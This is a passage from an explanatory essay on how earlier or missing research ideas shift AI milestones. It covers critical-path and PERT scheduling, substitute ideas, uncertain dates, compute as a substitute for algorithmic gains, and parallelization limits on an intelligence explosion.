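Researchers freed by an early idea can bring a milestone forward only if the next step can use them. Kelley and Walker met this limit on building sites, where a job might suit ten men but have working space for only five. In research, part of the limit comes from steps that must happen one after another.

Suppose that three of the large model's eight months go on a training run that nobody can speed up, and the other five on work that people can divide perfectly among themselves. Doubling the staff cuts the total to 5.5 months, and ten times the staff cuts it to 3.5. No number of people can get it below three, so the assistant can't arrive before month 49. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a result from computing, by which the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed up the whole. *The Novelty Bottleneck*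 (2026) extends the law to people working with AI.

Few jobs can be divided perfectly among workers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also draws on Brooks's law, under which communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 20 has 190. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds diminishing returns for a related reason. As the community grows, knowledge advances faster, so members have to stop more often to catch up with what others have found.

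These limits matter more if AI systems take over research, because the number of researchers could then grow very quickly. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models of economic growth have left out these limits. A factory with twice as much of every input can make at least twice as many goods, but doubling the number of researchers adds almost nothing if both halves write the same paper.

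The standard models allow for diminishing returns from adding researchers, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

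His model adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", the means of dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. The effective amount of research is the smaller of the raw research effort and the parallelization technology. To take an invented example, if a laboratory has 100 researchers and can coordinate the work of 150, its effective research effort is 100. Doubling the staff to 200 raises this only to 150, and hiring 2,000 more adds nothing until the laboratory finds a better way to organise them.

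The forecast for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and compress years of advances into months or less, therefore depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as quickly as effective research effort, the standard forecast holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

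Trammell does not estimate which case applies. His main numerical example responds to the suggestion that, with enough chips, one could run every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing just one takes over a terabyte. Storing them all with today's technology would take a cube whose side length in kilometres exceeds a 1 followed by a trillion zeros. The example rules out unlimited parallel search, but it gives little indication of where the practical limit lies, because nobody trains models by trying every setting.

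The bottlenecks Trammell considers more realistic are the ones that affect durations in a prerequisite graph. Training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier calculations. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes a technological advance such as faster chips. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's plans. Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of today's systems tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

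Trammell thinks that a shortage of research effort usually held back past advances more than the difficulty of using that effort in parallel did. If so, freeing a team six months sooner could often have mattered, and historical graphs should include resource links. He gives no data for this judgement.

Some evidence does support the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of whether growth in research effort would outrun diminishing returns after full automation. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates, and the central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If those values held and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take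 about five weeks.

Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace, the field would have to make two and a half years' worth of today's progress during a three-month run. That is possible only if runs get much shorter or if most progress doesn't have to wait for a new run. Chan and colleagues suggest that more efficient training could shorten runs, and that laboratories could repeatedly improve models they have already trained. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps would slow progress.

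Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds it particularly likely that each generation of AI needs some minimum time to produce the next. Growth would then speed up as machines took over the work, before settling at a fast but steady exponential rate. In a prerequisite graph, the generations form a single chain, so the minimum times add up. If the minimum is three months, ten generations take at least 30 months, however many researchers work on each. Ord also doubts that an AI system could improve without limit by redesigning only the software around an unchanged model. He does not extend this doubt to further training of an existing model, since that changes the model.

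Limited compute can also create a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a standard economic formula in which, for one choice of parameters, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise the pace of software progress only about 30-fold. The researchers in that case run short of chips for their experiments, whereas in Trammell's model they can run short of ways to work together even if they have plenty of chips.

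Trammell proposes an experiment to help measure his limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group got in a fixed time. They could then find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and test whether better coordination tools move it. The fixed time matters because ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and a longer test would mix up the two effects.

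## Allowing for substitute ideas and uncertain dates

So far we have assumed that no idea has a substitute and that we know every date exactly. Few real cases meet either condition. Substitutes mostly change how much the field would have lost without an idea. Uncertain dates also change how much it would have gained by having the idea sooner.

### The rule for substitutes

An advance may have several needs, and more than one idea may be able to meet each of them. The friends with the café needed somewhere to cook, for example, and either the lease or the food van would have done. The earliest substitute to arrive meets the need, and work on the advance can start once every need has something to meet it. The dating rule becomes:

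date of a need = the earliest date among its substitutes

date of an advance = the latest date among its needs + its own duration

Mathematicians who study scheduling call these AND/OR precedence constraints. *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints* (Möhring, Skutella and Stork, 1999) explains that a job must wait for all its predecessors under an AND constraint, but for at least one under an OR constraint. *Scheduling with AND/OR precedence constraints* (2004), by the same three, points out that traditional precedence constraints can't express a choice between alternatives.

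Erlebach, Kääb and Möhring (2003), in *Scheduling AND/OR-Networks on Identical Parallel Machines*, give the example of taking a product apart. A component may come out in any of several directions, once you have removed whatever blocks that direction. They draw each choice as an extra node that takes no time, with arrows into it from the alternatives and one arrow out to the waiting job. They also show that, with enough workers for every job, the network has a single earliest schedule, so two people who agree on the graph and the durations will get the same earliest dates.

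An AND/OR network can contain loops, which would make an ordinary project impossible. Suppose translation researchers and vision researchers can each either invent a method or borrow it from the other group. As long as one group can invent it alone, the other can then borrow it. If each group needed the other's version first, neither would ever get the method.

### Gating and necessity in numbers

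Suppose the chips in the chat assistant example arrive in month 30 instead of month 40. The architecture still comes in month 24 and the recipe in month 36. The laboratory already has the chips when the recipe is ready, so the architecture now gates the assistant. The large model comes in month 44 and the assistant in month 50.

Suppose also that another group would have published an equally good substitute architecture in month 33. Without the original, the recipe would be ready in month 45 and the assistant in month 59. Losing the original therefore delays the assistant by nine months, the gap between the two architectures. If the original instead comes 10 months early, in month 14, the recipe is ready in month 26, but the chips aren't ready until four months later. The assistant then arrives in month 44, only six months earlier than it otherwise would.

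The two limits differ because the substitute limits how long a missing architecture can hold up the field, while the wait for chips limits how much an early one can help. If the rival group had worked faster, the loss would have been smaller and the gain the same. In this example, the assistant comes 26 months after the original architecture, but never before month 44 or after month 59, so the architecture's exact date matters only between months 18 and 33.

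| Chips | Substitute architecture | Assistant | Original 10 months early | Original never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | None | Month 50 | 6 months sooner | Never arrives |
| Month 30 | Month 33 | Month 50 | 6 months sooner | 9 months later |
| Month 30 | Month 24 | Month 50 | 6 months sooner | No change |
| Month 40 | None | Month 54 | No change | Never arrives |
| Month 40 | Month 33 | Month 54 | No change | 5 months later |

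If the chips arrive in month 40 and the architecture has no substitute, the assistant needs the architecture, but having it 10 months sooner would not make the assistant arrive any earlier. The architecture does determine when the assistant arrives if the chips are ready in month 30 and a substitute follows in month 33, even though the assistant could eventually be built with the substitute instead.

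When both architectures appear in month 24, losing one of them doesn't delay the assistant, because the other is there. But having either of them 10 months sooner still brings the assistant forward by six months. So an idea can matter even if somebody else was about to have it. The field would probably have lost little without the idea, but could still have gained by having it sooner. When an advance needs two things that arrive at the same time, delaying either one delays the advance, but having only one of them sooner doesn't bring it forward.

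Even an idea that nobody used could have moved the milestone if it had come early enough. If the substitute had come six months sooner, in month 27, nothing would have changed, because the original would still have come first. If it had come 12 months sooner, in month 21, the assistant would have arrived three months earlier.

Leaving substitute ideas out of the graph is an easy mistake to miss. Erlebach and colleagues turn an AND/OR network into an ordinary one by keeping, for each choice, one alternative that arrives first, and all the earliest dates stay the same. A historian who follows citations back from a milestone does much the same thing, usually without meaning to, which makes the original architecture look necessary.

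### Substitutes that work less well

If a substitute is harder to use, you can give it a longer duration. Suppose researchers would have needed 18 months, instead of 12, to turn the month-33 architecture into a recipe. The recipe would have come in month 51 and the assistant in month 65, so losing the original would delay the assistant by 15 months. A substitute that needs more compute may also have to wait for later chips, in which case the graph needs an arrow from those chips to the substitute.

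The useful date for comparing substitutes is when each would have produced the recipe, since publication dates can be misleading. Suppose an older architecture had been in use for years when the original came out, and that without the original, researchers would have kept improving it until it yielded a good enough recipe in month 42. The older architecture would then have beaten even the easier version of the month-33 rival, and losing the original would cause a delay of only six months. The relevant substitute may therefore be a method that researchers abandoned rather than a new one they were about to publish.

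Some alternative ideas could never have reached the milestone as you defined it, however long people worked on them. These don't count as substitutes for that milestone, although they may for a less demanding one. An architecture can therefore be necessary for an assistant that passes a hard test but replaceable for one that passes an easy test.

### Estimating when a substitute would have arrived

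The best evidence is usually rival work that was under way when the original appeared. If a group already had a prototype or a draft paper, its members can often say how many more months they needed. This evidence is easy to miss, because a group that is beaten to publication may drop its project or rewrite it as an extension of the published method. The best available substitute may therefore have been the work of a team that was two months from publishing and never released a paper.

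Failed attempts are harder to interpret. They show that people were already looking for a solution. If the attempts failed for lack of data or fast chips that arrived soon afterwards, another attempt might have worked, so an early date for the substitute is plausible. If several capable groups had everything they needed and still missed the idea for years, a late date is more plausible.

A later rediscovery gives you a latest date for when an idea would have appeared without the first group, but only if the second group worked independently. The critical path method is a relatively clear case, because the Navy's team seems to have worked independently of DuPont. The Navy team's July 1958 report therefore gives a reasonable date for a substitute.

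Most later substitutes are more suspect, because the second group may have borrowed from the original. They may have used its code or tests, or just learned from it that the problem had a solution. Suppose that reading about the original architecture saved the rival group five months. Without it, they would have published in month 38 instead of month 33, and losing the original would have caused a delay of 14 months instead of nine. If their architecture was only a modified version of the original, it was not a substitute, because it would not have existed without the original.

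Borrowing from the original makes a substitute look earlier than it would have been. But an original can also make its substitutes look late, because people tend to stop searching once they have something that works. An alternative that appeared ten years later might have taken two years if the field had still needed it. So it makes sense to give a substitute a range of dates. The range can be quite wide if you only want to know the effect of a six-month delay, because a substitute's exact date matters only if it was less than six months behind.

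### Why average dates give the wrong answer

Suppose there are no substitutes and a forecaster knows every date except when the chips will arrive. They are equally likely to arrive in month 30 or month 40.

| Chips | Assistant | Assistant if the architecture comes 6 months early | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | Month 50 | Month 44 | 6 months |
| Month 40 | Month 54 | Month 54 | None |
| Average of these two outcomes | Month 52 | Month 49 | 3 months |
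| Calculated from the average chip date, month 35 | Month 50 | Month 49 | 1 month |

The assistant arrives in month 52 on average, but calculating from the average chip date gives month 50. Chips that arrive five months before their average date save no time, because the recipe isn't ready until month 36. Chips that arrive five months after it delay the assistant by four months, so early and late chips don't cancel out. In this example, using the average chip date also understates the gain from an early architecture, giving one month instead of three.

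The Navy's PERT method made the same mistake. It estimated a project's expected length by assigning each step its average duration and measuring the longest path. *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (Fulkerson, 1962) offered a correction that was usually much better and never worse. *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling* (Möhring, 2012) quotes a later report in which Fulkerson wrote that the usual practice always gives an optimistic estimate. He added that it was hard to judge PERT's usefulness from its popularity, because of "much hard-sell advertising and exaggerated claims".

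Möhring gives a short proof that PERT never overestimates a project's average length. PERT's estimate is the average length of the path that is longest on average. The project can't finish before that path does, so the project's average length is at least PERT's estimate. The two are equal only if that path is certain to be the longest.

How much this matters depends mainly on whether several paths are close in length. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) calculated the effect for two parallel paths whose lengths vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. One path averages 10 and the other averages 10 or less, so PERT's estimate for the project is always 10. The actual average is 10.00 if the other path averages 5, 10.04 if it averages 8, 10.35 if it averages 9.5, and 10.56 if it averages 10. With ten parallel paths that all average 10, PERT's estimate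 is still 10, but the actual average is 11.54.

The error shrinks when the paths share steps. In Van Slyke's simulations, two separate paths of five steps, with each step averaging 10, took 51.24 on average instead of 50. When the paths shared some steps, the average was between 50.80 and 51.09.

Van Slyke thought that a large fraction of real networks probably had one path long enough for PERT's shortcut to work. In an example from an Air Force handbook, PERT gave an expected length of 66.0 and simulation gave 67.0, which is close enough for most purposes. But *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) describes a real project in which the error was so large that a manager would think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. PERT is likely to go wrong when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and large uncertainty.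 The US Government Accountability Office still warns of this problem, which it calls "merge bias", in *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*.

Substitutes produce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the original architecture never appears, and two rival groups are each equally likely to publish a substitute in month 30 or month 36, independently of each other. Each group's average date is month 33, but the field waits until month 36 only if both are late. The chance of that is one in four, so the first substitute arrives in month 31.5 on average. With chips in month 30, losing the original delays the field by 7.5 months on average instead of nine. More rivals would shorten the delay further, unless they were all waiting for the same dataset.

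The date of a past milestone is usually on record, which rules out some dates for the advances it depended on. If the assistant came in month 50 and the large model took eight months, the chips can't have arrived after month 36. Suppose they became usable in either month 26 or month 34, with equal chance. An architecture that arrived six months early would then gain either six months or two, for an average of four. Using the average chip date, month 30, would give a gain of six months. Because average dates can make the gain look too large or too small, it is safer to calculate the gain in each case and then average the results.

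### The chance that an advance is critical

When dates are uncertain, there may be no single critical path. In the forecast, the path through the architecture sets the assistant's date if the chips arrive in month 30, and the path through the chips sets it if they arrive in month 40. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, explored the idea of "relative criticalness" for this situation. Van Slyke defined a step's "criticality index" as the probability that the step will be on the longest path. In the forecast, the index is 50% for the architecture, the recipe and the chips, and 100% for the large model.

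Listing every combination works for a small graph with a few uncertain dates. For larger graphs, Van Slyke recommended Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random duration for each step and finds the longest path. A step's criticality index is the share of draws in which it lies on that path. About 10,000 draws are enough to estimate this index to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. In 1963, this took up to 20 minutes of computer time for a network of 200 steps.

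To find the effect of an idea arriving earlier, you can calculate the milestone's date twice in each draw, once with the idea's original date and once with the earlier one. All the other random values should stay the same, so that any difference comes only from the change in the idea's date.

The index can rank steps very differently from PERT. In one of Van Slyke's small networks, each step on PERT's critical path had an index of 27%, while a step off that path had an index of 72% because it led to several parallel routes. Each of those routes was the longest in only about 14% of draws, but one of them was usually the longest. The same could happen with an architecture that many later methods build on. The architecture would probably be on the path that holds up a milestone, even if no single method was likely to be.

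Simulation doesn't improve the duration estimates, and Van Slyke called the problems of collecting them "just as grievous" as before. He ran the Air Force example with three differently shaped probability distributions, using the same optimistic, most likely and pessimistic figures. The average project length was 67.0, 71.7 or 77.6, depending on the distribution, but the same steps had high criticality indices each time. This is only one network, but it suggests you can be more confident about which advances were likely to be critical than about the dates.

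A high index doesn't guarantee a gain. Dodin and Elmaghraby (1985), in *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks*, count a path as critical if it is at least as long as every other path. If the recipe and the chips are certain to arrive in the same month, both have an index of 100% and neither has any drag. This can happen when you round dates to the nearest month.

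### Working out the expected shift

The criticality index also doesn't measure how far the milestone would move. The drag does, but it is uncertain whenever the dates are. In the forecast, the architecture's drag is six months if the chips arrive in month 30 and zero if they arrive in month 40.

Let D be the drag, and suppose that the idea comes d months sooner. The milestone then moves by d or D, whichever is smaller. To find the average, imagine bringing the idea forward a day at a time. The first day helps if there is any drag at all. Once you have already brought the idea forward by x months, the next day helps only if the drag is greater than x. Each day therefore adds, on average, one day multiplied by the probability that D is greater than x. Adding up all the days from zero to d gives:

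expected shift = ∫₀ᵈ P(D > x) dx

For the architecture, the probability that the drag exceeds x is 50% for any x below six months, and zero from six months on. Having the architecture six months early therefore gives an expected shift of 6 × 0.5 = 3 months, as in the table. Having it 10 months early also gives three months, because the extra four months never help.

The probability usually falls more gradually. Suppose the chips are equally likely to arrive at any time between months 30 and 40. The drag is greater than x months if they arrive before month 36 − x, which has a probability of (6 − x)/10 for x between zero and six. Getting the architecture six months early then gives an expected shift of 1.8 months. The first of those six months contributes 0.55 months, and the last contributes 0.05 months, or about a day and a half.

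In this version, the architecture has a 60% chance of being critical. Multiplying six months by 60% gives 3.6 months, twice the correct answer, because the drag is often greater than zero but less than six months. This shortcut gives an upper limit and is accurate only when the advance is small.

The formula works for an idea that helps if it comes even slightly earlier, but not for the unused substitute in month 33, which makes no difference unless it comes more than nine months sooner. For an idea like that, you can calculate the milestone's date with and without the change for each possible set of dates, then average the differences.

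### What an estimate should report

An average shift of three months is useful for adding up the effects of many ideas. It is a poor description of the architecture by itself, because the assistant would come either six months sooner or no sooner at all. An estimate should therefore give the range and the chance of no shift as well as the average. The forecast might read: "Having the architecture six months early would bring the assistant forward by zero to six months, with an average of three and a 50% chance of no change."

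An analysis should also name the assumption that most affects its answer. Changing one uncertain date at a time, while keeping the others fixed, shows how much the answer depends on each. Moving the chips from month 30 to month 40 removes the whole gain from an early architecture. Moving the substitute from month 28 to month 38 doesn't affect that gain, but with chips in month 30 it increases the delay from losing the original from four months to 14. The most important assumption therefore depends on whether the question is about an early idea or a missing one.

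A range of dates doesn't account for uncertainty about the arrows, such as whether the engineers in the earlier example waited for the chips or wrote software in the meantime. If you can't tell which happened, it is better to draw both graphs and report both answers.

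## Computing power as a prerequisite and as a substitute for ideas

In the chat assistant example, the laboratory needed both a recipe and faster chips, and neither could make up for a lack of the other. Real laboratories can often get the same result with a less efficient method by using more chips or training for longer. In a prerequisite graph, compute is therefore both a prerequisite for the milestone and a substitute for ideas that save compute.

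As a prerequisite, compute becomes available on a schedule that depends on chip factories, power supplies and how much money people will spend. Some compute is always available, so each compute node has to specify an amount, such as "a laboratory can afford a training run of 10²³ FLOP", and the date when that first becomes true. If laboratories can afford 10²¹ FLOP today and the amount grows 4.1-fold a year, they will reach 10²³ FLOP in 3.3 years.

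It is easier to estimate when compute could have replaced an idea than when most other substitutes could have. A rival team that dropped its project may have left no record, but the growth of compute is fairly well documented, so you can calculate roughly when there would have been enough of it to do without the idea.

### How long compute takes to replace an idea

Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given test score. A laboratory without the method would need twice as much compute to reach the same score. The method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same result, is 2.

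If compute grows r-fold a year, it grows by a factor of rᵗ in t years. It makes up for an idea with a gain of g once rᵗ = g, so:

waiting time in years = ln g / ln r

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier estimate that the transformer's gain was equivalent to 60 times more compute. At the historical rate, compute would have grown that much in 2.9 years. The paper puts the gain from a better scaling recipe at 3.7-fold, or about 11 months of compute growth. For mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each piece of text, it uses a twofold gain, or about six months.

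The wait depends on the logarithm of the gain, so an error in the gain has a limited effect. If the transformer's gain were 120 instead of 60, the wait would be only six months longer. The choice among several growth rates can matter more.

| Growth per year | What grew at this rate | Wait for a gain of 2 | Wait for a gain of 3.7 | Wait for a gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
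| 4.1-fold | Training compute of notable models, 2010 to 2024 | 6 months | 11 months | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | World stock of AI compute in 2025 | 8 months | 14 months | 3.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 17 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.49-fold | Performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023 | 21 months | 39 months | 10.3 years |

The first, fourth and fifth rates are current rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for the first. The third comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The first row is the natural choice for a laboratory at the frontier today. The last row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing and laboratories had to rely on better chips for the same money.

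Growth in computing power at the frontier may well slow. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, and Epoch AI points out that a company can do this only while it can still take share from others. The five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still gain share, but perhaps only for a few years. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If growth fell from fivefold to threefold a year, a 60-fold gain would take 3.7 years instead of 2.5, and good ideas would be harder to do without.

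For a past milestone, the best growth rate to use is the one for the kind of model in question. According to Epoch AI, compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, perhaps because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. At that rate, growth in compute would have matched a 60-fold gain in 1.8 years. But laboratories might have spent less on language models if they had only had LSTMs to train. The transformer may therefore have caused part of the 9.5-fold growth, in which case 1.8 years is too short an estimate of the wait without it.

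If an old method stops improving before it reaches the milestone, no amount of compute will get it there, so the new idea's compute-equivalent gain and waiting time are undefined. The new idea is then necessary, in the sense used earlier, unless some other method can take its place. Compute-equivalent gain also measures only the amount of calculation, not how long it takes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that moves less data around inside the chip. It cut the training time of their larger model from 484 minutes to 320 but left the amount of calculation almost unchanged. By the formula, losing FlashAttention would make almost no difference, although training would take about half as long again.

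### Which milestones move

Even if a waiting time of 2.9 years means that an idea brought everything after it forward by up to 2.9 years, it doesn't follow that having the idea six months sooner would have brought everything forward by another six months. People sometimes infer both from the waiting time.

Define a laboratory's effective compute as its actual compute multiplied by the gains of all the efficiency ideas it has. Suppose a milestone happens as soon as effective compute reaches some threshold E. For one idea with a gain of g, there are two dates to work out:

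- the early date, when actual compute reaches E/g, which is enough if the laboratory has the idea
- the late date, when actual compute reaches E, which is enough without it.

The gap between the early and late dates is the waiting time, ln g / ln r. The laboratory can reach the milestone with the idea and a moderate amount of compute, or with a larger amount of compute alone. By the rule for substitutes, the first route is ready at the later of the idea's date and the early date, and the milestone happens as soon as either route is ready. The milestone's date is therefore the middle one of the early date, the late date and the idea's date.

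In an invented example, compute grows fourfold a year and the idea has a gain of 16, so the waiting time is two years. The idea arrives in month 36. The table shows what happens to five milestones, in order of increasing threshold, if the idea arrives in month 30 instead.

| Milestone | Early date | Late date | Idea in month 36 | Idea in month 30 | Gain from the early idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
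| A | Month 4 | Month 28 | Month 28 | Month 28 | None |
| B | Month 9 | Month 33 | Month 33 | Month 30 | 3 months |
| C | Month 18 | Month 42 | Month 36 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| D | Month 34 | Month 58 | Month 36 | Month 34 | 2 months |
| E | Month 42 | Month 66 | Month 42 | Month 42 | None |

Milestone A comes too soon to benefit from the idea in either history. The laboratory reaches milestone E in month 42 in both, because by then its effective compute is the same whether it has had the idea for six months or a year. Every later milestone also falls on the same day in both histories. Without the idea, however, milestone E would have come two years later, in month 66.

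So if an efficiency idea is available in both histories before effective compute reaches the threshold, its exact date doesn't affect when the milestone is reached. Changing that date moves only the milestones reached between the idea's new and old dates, including any that the laboratory reaches as soon as the idea arrives. In the example, every milestone with a late date between months 36 and 60 happens in month 36. If the lack of one idea was holding up several milestones, you would therefore expect a burst of records when the idea came out, followed by a return to the pace set by compute.

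This result holds only if the timing of everything else stays the same. An early idea could attract investors, and if the extra money brought the growth curve of compute forward by two months, all the later milestones would come two months sooner. An early idea could also let somebody find a second idea sooner, one that might otherwise still be missing when compute reaches the next threshold. The result also requires "in hand" to mean that the laboratory can use the idea in a full-sized training run.

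### Measuring what the ideas were worth

All of this depends on knowing how much each idea improved efficiency, which Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure by experiment. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of published language models and concluded that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers began with ablations, replacing individual components of a transformer with older versions to see how much worse it got. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each version, they measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

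| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW) in place of the classic one | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Any of three schedules for adjusting the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small. Growth in compute at the historical rate would match the largest of them in a little over five months.

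The gains also didn't multiply as people usually assume. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of its components changed back to something like the 2017 versions. Multiplying the gains from the separate components gave a predicted 3.55-fold gain for the modern design, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. The predicted gain is equivalent to about 11 months of waiting, and the measured gain to about two and a half months. Adding up the separate waits for the four ideas would therefore greatly overstate the time they saved together.

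I don't put much weight on the exact size of this effect, because the figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, and Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7 when they compared individual training runs instead. Sanderson and colleagues tested a different set of changes on a model with about 50 million parameters. They measured gains of 1.84 from layer normalisation, 1.87 from rotary encoding and 1.06 from FlashAttention. Those multiply to 3.65, close to the 3.48 they measured for all three together. So there is evidence that gains can overlap, but not that they always overlap heavily.

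### A gap that grows with compute

The small changes left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained. Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models. They explain the gap by arguing that some ideas produce larger gains at larger scale.

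To test this, they trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and then asked how the best loss fell as compute rose. Text is never completely predictable, so part of the loss, which they put at 1.9, would remain however good the model. They fitted the rest with a power law:

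excess loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and A and α are constants for each design. A larger α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each doubling of compute cut the excess loss by about 6.2% for the transformer and 4.5% for the LSTM.

The difference per doubling is small, but it accumulates. At an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5, which takes a better model, it needed 29 times as much. The first figure is within the range of the experiments, but the second relies on extending the LSTM's fitted curve to roughly eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Extending both curves further, to the compute in use in 2017, gives a factor of about 77, a little more than Ho and colleagues' 60. The retro transformer's α was 0.089, nearly the same as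 the modern one's, so the later refinements seem to have helped about equally at every size.

Extending the curves to 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and changing the scaling recipe contributes 3.7, a figure Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas. All the other ideas they counted contribute 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, and on that measure the first two account for 88% of the total.

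It is also the right measure for timing, because the time compute growth takes to match a gain is proportional to the logarithm of that gain. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, matching a 3,360-fold gain takes 5.8 years. The transformer accounts for 4.2 of those years, the scaling recipe for 11 months and everything else for about eight months.

A growing gap can also make new ideas seem more numerous than they were. Suppose laboratories train the same design, a transformer with mixture of experts, on more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone drawing a prerequisite graph from the LSTM comparison might look for new ideas behind each year's progress, even though the design hadn't changed.

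### Why the simple waiting time is too short

The formula for the waiting time needs a correction when the gap grows with compute. Suppose an LSTM uses this year's whole compute budget, and a transformer can match it with a tenth as much. The measured gain is 10, and if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the simple formula gives a wait of 1.6 years.

But if the field had the transformer, it would train it on the whole budget too. Going from a tenth of the budget to all of it divides the transformer's excess loss by 10^0.093, or about 1.24. To catch up, the LSTM has to divide its own excess loss by the same amount. If this takes k times the budget, then k^0.067 = 10^0.093, so k = 10^(0.093/0.067), which is about 24. The LSTM therefore needs 24 times this year's compute, and the wait is 2.3 years. In general:

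waiting time = (α of the new method / α of the old method) × ln g / ln r

where g is the gain measured at the compute the old method has now. For the transformer and the LSTM, the correction makes the wait about 39% longer.

You could avoid the correction by measuring the gap at the level the transformer reaches with the whole budget. That would give a gap of 24 directly, and the simple formula would be right for that level, but the wait it gives would be too short for later levels. Each year of progress with transformers would take 1.39 years with LSTMs, so a field without the transformer would keep falling further behind. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the gap grows from 77 at 2017 compute to 352 at 2023 compute, and the wait grows from 3.1 years to 4.2.

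None of this changes the result about thresholds. A growing gap moves the late date further from the early one, but the milestone still happens on the middle of the three dates. Losing the transformer for good would delay later milestones more than earlier ones, but having it six months sooner would still not bring forward milestones reached well after 2017.

The full wait probably overestimates what the field would have lost, because somebody would have found the idea in the meantime. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a growing efficiency gap makes this more likely. By 2026, even a very badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, which researchers would find hard to miss. Once they found the transformer, they would get the whole larger gain at once and be back where they would have been anyway, apart from the time needed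 to learn how to use it.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments are very small. The final ones took three days on eight already-old V100 chips. The largest models used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 assume that a straight line on a logarithmic graph continues over about another 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation affects the result by changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they didn't.

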